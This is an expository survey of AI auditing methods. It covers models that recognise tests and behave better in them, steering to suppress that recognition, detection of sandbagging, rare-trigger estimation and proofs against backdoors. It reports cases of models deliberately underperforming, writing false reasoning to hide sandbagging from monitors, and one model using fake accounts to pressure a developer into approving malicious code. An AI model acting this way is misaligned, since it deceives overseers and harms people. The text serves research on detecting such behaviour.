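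An audit's failures on models with planted behaviors are easier to interpret than its successes. A single model that passes an audit despite having a known hidden behavior proves that passing doesn't guarantee the behavior's absence. If the audit does find a planted behavior, an auditor still needs a further argument that it would find an unplanned one.

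## Models that behave differently when tested

An auditor can put any date or phrase in a prompt, so a test can include a planted trigger. A model that misbehaves only when it believes its situation is real is harder to test, because everything an auditor sends it is part of a test. Such a model needs evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test. The better it is at this, the weaker the evidence from its good behavior on tests, however many the auditor runs.

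The earlier formula for the chance of missing a rare trigger, (1 − e)^m, also applies when the trigger is the model's judgment that nobody is testing it. If the model recognizes every test, e is zero and the auditor is certain to miss the trigger, however large m is. If the model also recognizes real use, the trigger is present in every real request. However many tests the auditor runs, the estimate of risk must then be wrong by at least L/2 for the safe network, the unsafe one, or both, where L is the harm that the trigger adds.

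Interventions might help with a model that behaves differently when tested in a way they couldn't with one triggered by a random password. The model has to compute from its input whether it is in a test. An auditor who found the result could overwrite it and see how the model behaves when it processes a test input as real.

### How often models recognize a test

In 2024 Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, was searching a long text for a fact when it remarked, unprompted, that it might be in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites this case and another in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose.

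These observations were scattered, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, now finds awareness of being tested in nearly every run of some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

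A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, so some of the 96% of runs in which it raised the possibility may still be useful evidence. A cautious auditor who counted only the other runs would keep 40 of every 1,000 clean runs. By the rule of three, those 40 would put an upper bound of 7.5% on the rate of misbehavior, compared with 0.3% for the full 1,000. Even those 40 wouldn't be a fair sample of real use, because the model may have recognized some of the tests without mentioning it.

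Anthropic also looks for cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an automated investigator examines the model's internals for each transcript of a behavioral audit, and a second model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal recognition of a test seems to have influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

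Smaller open models also distinguish tests from deployment internally. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness increases with model size as a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found that a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all of them, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Given a random test prompt and a random deployment prompt, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would still score the deployment prompt as more test-like 30% of the time.

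### Awareness and changed conduct

A model can recognize every test and behave the same way regardless. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model takes itself to be in a test, and b the share of real runs in which it does. Let p_T be its rate of misbehavior when it believes it is in a test, and p_R the rate when it believes the situation is real. If nothing else differs between tests and use, then

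rate in use − rate in tests = (a − b)(p_R − p_T)

Suppose a is 0.96, b is 0.10, p_R is 5% and p_T is zero. The auditor then sees misbehavior in 0.2% of runs, while users encounter it in 4.5%. If p_R and p_T are equal, awareness doesn't distort the test results, however common it is. Figures like AISI's 96% measure only a. Cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

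A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the change in behavior can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into an illegitimate shortcut. Adding only a sentence at the start of the prompt, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

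The added sentence may do more than inform the model, since telling it that somebody measures its behavior comes close to asking it to behave. The 34% isn't a clean estimate of p_R either, because Fable 5.2 may have recognized some honeypots without the sentence, in which case the real gap is wider. There is some sign of this in peralice's other results. Across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression is that it misreports its results and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. This comparison rests on one control task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls all of it tentative.

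Models also mistake real situations for tests, so b isn't zero. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. The model used fake accounts to press a developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In these reruns, the model frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

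A mistaken belief that the situation was simulated may not explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A written remark that "this is probably a simulation" is therefore weak evidence of what caused the behavior that followed. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct alongside such a remark deserves much less weight, because a model that behaves well only in tests would behave the same way.

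XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because training improved or because the models recognized that they were being tested. Test records can't settle this dispute. Suppose the measured rate of attacks falls from 20% to 1%. Training could have cut p_R from 20% to 1%, or p_R could still be 20%, with the newer model recognizing 95% of tests and never attacking in those. Both explanations predict the same test results, but they predict very different behavior in use.

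The organizations that run the tests acknowledge the problem. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 did not seem to share the sabotage tendencies of Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, but cited evaluation awareness as a reason for caution. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more widespread than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

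### Suppressing the recognition

The usual intervention is a form of activation steering. Researchers record activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, and take the difference between the averages as a direction v. They then subtract a multiple of it while the model works on a test:

h′ = h − αv

If v carries the model's recognition of a test, the steered model should treat the test as real, and any change in its behavior estimates p_R − p_T. Anthropic tried this kind of suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The September 2025 system card reported that it made misbehavior more common in some tests, so the model's good scores on those tests had depended partly on recognizing them as tests.

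Nobody knew what Sonnet 4.5 would have done in real use. Hua, Qin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025) by building a model whose behavior they knew in both settings. They first trained it on documents stating that it writes type hints (a kind of optional Python annotation) during evaluations but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means a test. They then trained it further to reinforce the habit. The finished model wrote more type hints when it had reason to think it was in an evaluation.

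Steering made this model write code as it did in deployment even when the cue was present. The researchers had computed the steering vector from the original model, before it learned the habit. An auditor of a real model might also have to take the vector from an earlier version, because the auditor has no labeled examples of the model's misbehavior. This case is still favorable because the researchers had planted a single, harmless habit and knew what success would look like.

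The method has also worked on behavior that nobody planted, though in small models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models and also removed features typical of tests from the prompts. On 200 prompts that the models strongly associated with evaluation, doing both changed behavior 70.58% of the time on average, more than doing either alone.

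A success rate like that could greatly improve an audit. If 1,000 steered runs were clean, and the model had treated 700 of them as real, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misbehavior in use, compared with 7.5% for the 40 runs in the earlier example. The auditor could claim the lower figure only after establishing that the model behaved in those 700 runs as it does in use, and a count of changed answers doesn't establish that.

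### What a clean steered run depends on

The auditor must first find the model's internal representation of being tested, rather than a feature that merely accompanies tests. Test prompts often have multiple-choice options, a fixed answer format and tidy wording, which real requests lack. A probe could separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly by detecting the format. Subtracting the direction it found would weaken the format signal in later layers, but would not affect any detection of the test that relied on other cues. Singh and Chaudhary found that their smaller models did rely on format, while larger ones more often detected tests from their content. A vector that works on a small model may therefore target the wrong feature in a large one.

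The layer with the best AUROC is where the two sets of prompts are easiest to separate, but recognizing a test may affect the model's behavior at a different layer. Hua, Qin and colleagues had better evidence, because steering changed a habit that they knew depended on recognizing a test. As a useful positive control, an auditor could train a similar harmless habit into a copy of the model under audit and check that the vector switches it off. However, a vector that controls type hints might not control sabotage.

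The direction also has to be the only route from recognition to behavior. Singh and Chaudhary's combined method did better than steering alone, which suggests that steering left some recognition in place. Even the combined method left behavior unchanged on about 59 of the 200 prompts. The models may have behaved the same way in real use on some of those, so the rate alone doesn't show how many were failures of the method. Models that reason in writing have another route, because a steered model can write down a suspicious detail and conclude from its own text that it is in a test. Later components may also compensate for a suppressed signal, as they do after some ablations.

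Finally, the intervention must not just damage the model. A large enough steering vector in almost any direction changes behavior, so researchers should compare the chosen vector with random ones of the same length and check that the steered model still does ordinary tasks as well as before. Without that comparison, an increase in misbehavior might only mean that steering weakened the model's safety training. Damage can also hide misbehavior, which is at least as serious an error, because a damaged model may be too incompetent to carry out a plan that the intact model would. Steering may also create an internal state that no prompt can produce, so bad behavior under steering is only a reason to investigate further until someone finds an input that causes it.

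If all of these assumptions held, steering would let an auditor observe how the model behaves when it treats a test as real, which ordinary tests can't do. If steering increases misbehavior in a well-controlled experiment, that is useful even under weaker assumptions, because it shows that the clean scores depended on something other than generally good conduct. A clean result is reliable only if every assumption holds, and even then it covers only the sampled inputs. The steered model could treat the test as real and still have another trigger, such as a password, that no test input contains.

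### Abilities that models withhold

A model that recognizes a test can also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers might sandbag too, by training a model to fail tests of dangerous abilities in order to avoid restrictions, or by removing such an ability so superficially that the right prompt brings it back.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning detect only some sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which, 16–36% of the time, frontier models hid their sandbagging from the monitor by writing false reasoning.

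To study detection, researchers need models with a known ability that they don't normally show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024). A password-locked model imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password, so anyone with the password can measure its real ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability completely. It could also recover abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover, including some locked with a different password. This was encouraging because a few examples are too few to teach a model a difficult skill from scratch. However, the method requires correct demonstrations, which are hardest to write for the tasks that matter most.

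### Noise that raises scores

Random damage can also reveal a withheld ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise in a network's weights should almost never make an honest model much better, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model hold back. They added normally distributed noise at 100 strengths, with five random draws, and measured

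φ = best score with noise / score without noise

Most of the sandbagging models were ordinary models prompted to answer incorrectly. Two others were password-locked. The table shows selected results.

| Model and test | φ, full effort | φ, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
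| DeepSeek 7B, password-locked, school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, password-locked, hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, incentive to fail, school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The result for Mistral Large is the most relevant to evaluation awareness. The model was told in its system prompt to perform as well as possible. While opening files to find its task, it found a developer's note stating that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. Nobody told it to fail, but it solved only two thirds of 30 problems and mentioned in its reasoning that it needed to stay below the threshold. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and did not comment on the note. Steering requires a hypothesis about where the model represents its situation, whereas noise bypassed that representation without one.

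The ratio compares the best of about 500 noisy runs with a single baseline, so some honest models will exceed 1 by luck. Across all the models and tests, the highest average for full effort was 1.143 and the lowest for sandbagging was 1.178, so a single threshold for all of them would have little margin. A simple classifier based on φ was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't seen in training, and a linear one was right 86.7% of the time.

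A high ratio also doesn't always mean that the noise restored an ability. A model that deliberately answers four-option questions wrongly might score 5%. Noise that reduced it to guessing would raise the score to 25%, a ratio of 5. The auditor would correctly detect the sandbagging but learn nothing about what the model knows. Guessing can't explain the result for Mistral Large, which had to work out its answers instead of choosing from a list.

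Tice and colleagues point out that the method works only if noise disrupts the sandbagging more than it disrupts the ability. A difficult task may depend on more fragile computations than a school test does. If so, noise would destroy the ability first and the score would only fall. Only one of their cases involved neither an instruction nor a lock, and they leave open whether the method would work on sandbagging that arises in training.

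### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK institute tested whether a blue team could detect sandbagging when a red team was trying to hide it. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the blue team had to identify which ones. The blue team could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be harmless. It had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes for deception, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

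The blue team's judgment of a model counted as correct only if the team gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or a harmless model at most a 50% chance.

| Model | What the red team had made | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
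| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model padded with idle layers | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it flagged all three harmless models and said it was confident that only Cedar, which was not one of the three, was fit for deployment. Its one correct classification in that phase, of Oak, was partly luck. It estimated a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking tasks, where it was, but a 92% probability on a set of reasoning tasks, where Oak was performing as well as it could.

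The red team had trained both sandbagging models to imitate the weaker model's answers, so their mistakes didn't look deliberate. When Taylor and colleagues asked Cedar to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 without its password and 11, the correct answer, with it. The weaker model answered 6. The passwords were also hard to guess. Cedar's was a string of tokens that language models don't normally encounter, and Oak performed at its full ability only when its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

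White-box evidence would have helped somewhat. The deception probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks. But they also responded to the double negatives that the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors, which would have made the test harder for the probes. After the game, the two teams tried sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically for sandbagging, and adding noise to the activations. All three showed promise, but Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of them would have let the blue team win. The noise experiment is the closest thing to an adversarial test of that method, but the teams already knew which models were sandbagging when they ran it.

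Training worked best, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on it. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models weren't sandbagging did not recover the hidden abilities. This is less hopeful than the earlier result of Greenblatt and colleagues, because it means an auditor needs a demonstration for each kind of ability under suspicion. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or train any model on the hacking tasks, where it would probably have caught Oak.

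The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models. Baobab, for example, improved on a set of difficult science questions, and this would have been hard to distinguish from a recovered ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this kind of training to remove any possible sandbagging, without first deciding whether the model is sandbagging. A developer who only needs to measure the model's capability doesn't have to know why its score rose.

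### What a failed recovery proves

When an auditor tries to recover an ability and the score stays low, either the model lacks the ability or the method wasn't good enough. How far the result should reassure the auditor depends on how often the method succeeds on models that do have a hidden ability. If p is the initial probability of a hidden ability and r is the method's success rate, then after a failure

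probability of a hidden ability = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

With p = 10% and r = 90%, a failure lowers the probability to 1.1%. But nobody knows r for the models that matter. In the game, training recovered both sandbagging models, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. At that rate, a failure would lower the probability only from 10% to 8%.

Both successes were also on password-locked models, which Taylor and colleagues warn may be easier to recover than models that sandbag because of their own goals. A model with its own goals might resist the training. But a model that reasons in writing about whether to sandbag may be easier to catch than one with a built-in lock. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite a network so that training by gradient descent doesn't change it, so in the worst case r is zero for any method that relies on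 such training.

A successful recovery is much stronger evidence. If a model solves hard problems after one demonstration, or after the auditor adds noise to its weights, it has the ability, whatever it scored before. Tests of ability can therefore establish a lower bound on what a model can do, and interventions can raise that bound, but neither can establish an upper bound.

The organizers of the game had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability, so their rules forbade harmless models from scoring more than five percentage points below the originals. Baobab and Maple lost about ten points on the hacking tasks as a side effect of fine-tuning. The red team had made both models without intending to hide anything in them, but it could not easily rule out that they were sandbagging, so it dropped those tasks for both.

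## Estimates and proofs that do not rest on sampled inputs

The audits described so far run the network on inputs that someone chose or drew at random. But the weights determine what the network does on every input, so an auditor might be able to calculate how often a behavior occurs, or prove that it never occurs, without running any input that triggers it.

The ReLU gate that opens when w·x exceeds 6 is an easy case. The earlier estimate that one test input in a billion opens it came from the formula for the normal distribution and required no sampled inputs.

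### Probabilities too small to sample

Low-probability estimation generalizes this calculation. Given a model, an exact rule for generating random inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the auditor tries to estimate the probability of a "yes" when it is too small to measure by sampling. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

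Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a particular token is a model's top choice for the next word, when this happens very rarely. They tested transformers with one to four layers and ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to usually produce even one example.

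Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change, as Angell and colleagues did for a model's answers. If D is the original distribution, the probability of the event is

p = E[ (D(x)/q(x)) · 1(the event occurs on x) ], with x drawn from q

Suppose the event occurs on one prompt in 100 under q, and each of those prompts is a million times as likely under q as under D. The estimate is then 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 100 million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find prompts that favor the target token.

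Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of an event without a prompt that causes it. It fits a distribution to the model's final activations or logits on ordinary prompts and extends that distribution into the range where the event would occur. One version splits each final activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines parts from different prompts. This gives 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 runs. Swapping components between inputs similarly opened the gate that needed features A and B, and both methods have the same weakness. Some combinations may never occur in a real run, and others may occur more often than independence implies.

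Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that cause the event. Suppose a network misbehaves when the SHA-256 hash of its input (a scrambled 256-bit summary) begins with 60 zero bits. The only known way to find such an input is to try about 10¹⁸ inputs. An auditor who recognized the hash function in the weights could still estimate the probability as 2⁻⁶⁰, because the bits of a hash behave like coin flips.

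In transformers of up to four layers, these methods can measure a behavior that occurs on one prompt in a billion if the auditor has written down the rule that generates the prompts. They can't show that the behavior never occurs.

### Beating sampling by reasoning from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, wants to estimate such probabilities by deduction from a network's structure. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) illustrates the aim with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An auditor who knows this can multiply the three probabilities to get one in 10¹⁸. Measuring them separately takes about a million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

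Neyman calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure in this way. Suppose a network's output is 0 or 1, its structure gives no reason to expect one more than the other, and 100 test inputs all produce 1. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the output is probably always 1. A mechanistic estimate would count those 100 inputs as 1 but still give every other input even odds, because nothing in the structure suggests that the tested inputs are typical. The Center conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic estimator can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

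In May 2026 the Center proved a case of this for networks with random weights. To illustrate the idea, suppose a single neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The weighted sum is then normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An average over 1,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.09.

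In a deeper network, the values that leave one layer are correlated and no longer exactly normal. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore summarizes the distribution of these values at each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. To update the cumulants from layer to layer, the method uses an exact formula for multiplying by a weight matrix and an approximate one for applying the activation function. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

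For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experimental results for ReLU networks were consistent with it. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

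The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the end of a network with four hidden layers so that its output measured how often a value exceeded a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their method had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost certainly miss. It remained more accurate than the other methods they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer.

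These accuracy guarantees are averages over random weights, so they don't rule out a trigger in a particular network. An attacker who chooses the weights can make the estimate wrong, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling such networks would require information about how the weights were chosen. The random-feature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this need, because no efficient estimator given only the weights can distinguish the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones.

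### Networks that have been through training

Training also selects weights. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, and the method would need information about which ones to track. The Center hopes to supply this as "advice" updated at every step of training. So far, Wu and colleagues have used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random during training.

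Summarizing a network one layer at a time can also lose essential information. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example from Thomas Read. The first layer outputs both x and h(x), where h is a complicated function whose output looks like a coin flip. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. An estimator that doesn't track how h(x) depends on x treats the results as two independent coin flips and puts the probability of a match at 50%. The Center concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

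To study trained networks, the Alignment Research Center published a collection of very small ones, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Its *AlgZoo* describes work on three of them, which are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | Can an estimate from the weights match sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes, easily |
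| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

When the input is two numbers, the difference between the network's two logits is a linear function of the inputs within each of a few regions. In most regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In two regions, the coefficients are almost equal, which tilts the boundary between the two answers slightly. The tilt implies an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

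Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers explained five of the 16 hidden neurons, which track the largest number so far or the largest number excluding one recent entry. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the errors from treating small weights as zero add up. Nobody has turned this partial explanation into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and the Center says matching sampling on this and most of its other larger models would be a major breakthrough.

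GPT-2 Small has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as that network. Accuracy is also easier to assess than the presence of a trigger, because errors on one input in 20 are common enough to measure with a few thousand samples.

### A trigger that nobody can write down

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, doubts that the method will become useful. One of his objections in *Low Probability Estimation* is that the weights don't reveal what inputs the network will receive. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on the people who write the prompts.

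The Center replies that an estimate needs to use only the information the model has learned. If the model has learned that untruth and unkindness tend to occur together, a good explanation of its weights should include that correlation. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for some purposes but doubts that most models "know" how often users will provoke them. After a year at the Center, he still couldn't explain what it means to have as much information as the training process about a strange and unlikely output.

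Another objection uses an example that Matolcsi credits to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well until a prompt contains the two primes, and then try to seize power. It can check them by multiplying them. When people eventually have enough computing power to factor the number, the primes will appear somewhere in the model's input.

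An auditor who writes down an input distribution today assigns that prompt almost no probability, because random digits would match the right factors less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then be below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is correct for that distribution but useless as a warning. Training the model to reduce this estimate wouldn't help either, because the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

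The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in 2024 that if a model can detect an opportunity that auditors can't anticipate or construct, they can't determine from their own inputs whether it will behave catastrophically. The Center is more hopeful about detecting a model that behaves well whenever it classifies its input as a test. Such a model will probably misclassify a test as real use occasionally, perhaps too rarely for anyone to observe, and a good estimate would include that small probability. A model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't have this source of error.

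Neyman's more specific answer is to allow distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, "two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048" exactly describes a distribution whose probability falls entirely on the trigger, but nobody can draw an example from it today. An estimator that works by deduction doesn't need an example, because it could reason that, by definition, the numbers will pass the model's check.

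This seems right in principle, and no method based on running inputs could do it. But a person or an automated search still has to come up with the description. If the 617-digit number is legible in the weights, it would be a strong hint, though an attacker could obfuscate it. The answer also requires an estimator that can apply this kind of reasoning to a large trained model, and the Center can't yet match sampling on a model with 432 parameters. Matolcsi knows of no solution to the problem.

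### Proving a claim about every input in a region

An estimate can be wrong without warning, so a certificate against hidden behavior would ideally be a proof. The proof needs an exact description of the network, the set of inputs and the bad output, and it must show that no input in the set produces that output. The usual approach is bound propagation, which passes the whole set of inputs through the network at once and tracks the values each neuron could take.

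Consider a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

The last unit is a gate like the earlier one that needed both feature A and feature B. The simplest form of bound propagation computes a range for each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, so this method cannot rule out that the sum exceeds 1.5 and opens the gate.

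In fact the gate never opens, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. Separate ranges lose the information that both units depend on the same difference. A better method bounds each unit with a straight line. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

Since 1 is less than 1.5, the gate stays shut on every input in the square. Activation patching could cause a false alarm here, because copying h₂ from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0) makes both units equal to 1 and opens the gate.

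The proof covers only inputs inside the square. On the input (2, 0), which is outside it, h₁ is 2 and the gate opens. Like a test, the proof therefore cannot reveal a trigger that lies outside the region the auditor chose.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

In larger networks, the straight-line bounds are too loose to settle every question. The auditor can tighten them by analyzing a ReLU's on and off cases separately, but each split doubles the number of cases, so 100 undecided ReLUs produce about 10³⁰ cases.

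No known method avoids this growth for all networks, because the exact problem is NP-hard, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle made of m clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". If s is the sum of a clause's three terms, with "not x₃" counted as 1 − x₃, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. A final unit, ReLU(sum of the clause values − (m − 1)), outputs 1 only if all the clauses are true. (A few extra units can prevent inputs between 0 and 1 from reaching that value.) Proving that the output never reaches 1 therefore requires proving that no assignment of the variables makes every clause true, a standard NP-hard problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly for every list of clauses.

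An estimate may be possible where a proof isn't. The Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example with five variables and three clauses, where each clause is false for one assignment in eight. If the clauses were independent, (7/8)³, or 67%, of assignments would satisfy all three. The true figure is 62.5%. This kind of estimate is right on average for clauses chosen at random, but it could be badly wrong if someone chose the clauses to have a hidden solution.

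Practical verifiers sometimes return "unknown", but when they return "safe", the property being checked holds for every input in the region.

### Excluding small patches in small classifiers

The most direct attempts to prove that a network has no backdoor involve image classifiers. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) looked for triggers made of a 3-by-3 patch of pixels. When stamped at a fixed position on pictures of handwritten digits, the patch makes the network report a label the attacker chose. There are about 5 × 10²¹ possible patches and 676 positions for each, far too many to test.

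For each position of the nine-pixel patch, the method lets those pixels take any value from black to white, keeps the rest of the picture fixed, and propagates bounds through the network to the output. If the bounds show that no values of the nine pixels can produce the target label, no patch at that position works on that picture. A backdoor has to use the same patch on many pictures, so the method also checks whether one set of nine values could produce the target label on several pictures at once.

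They tested 51 networks, most with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. In 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target label, they proved that no patch works on all of the first 100 test pictures, excluding those that the network misclassified or already assigned the target label. The proofs covered networks with up to 1,024 neurons per layer, but the claim is weak because it does not rule out a patch that works on all but one of the pictures.

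To make a stronger claim, Pham and Sun combined proof with sampling. If a patch works on 90% of pictures, it works on all five randomly drawn pictures at least 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the verifier can clear at most 41% of such draws. If it clears many more than that, there is probably no such patch. For one network and target label 0, 95 draws were enough. Of six networks tested this way, three passed for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. When Pham and Sun lowered the patch's assumed success rate to 80%, more runs reached the time limit of two to ten hours.

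In one small network that nobody had tampered with, the search found two patches that each triggered a hidden behavior at least 80% of the time.

The method can exclude a fixed 3-by-3 patch that works on at least 90% of pictures, in networks with up to 250 hidden neurons. The proof covers every possible patch, but only a random sample of pictures. It doesn't exclude a patch that works on one picture in ten, or a trigger that changes with the picture. Pham and Sun point out that excluding triggers that change with the picture would be much harder, since it would also mean proving that the network has no adversarial examples.

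### Proofs built from explanations

A proof may be shorter if the auditor understands how the network works. Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small one-layer transformers that report the largest of a few numbers. One can prove such a model's accuracy by running every input, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already give 16.8 million inputs. With an explanation of how the model's attention favors larger numbers, a proof can cover many inputs at once.

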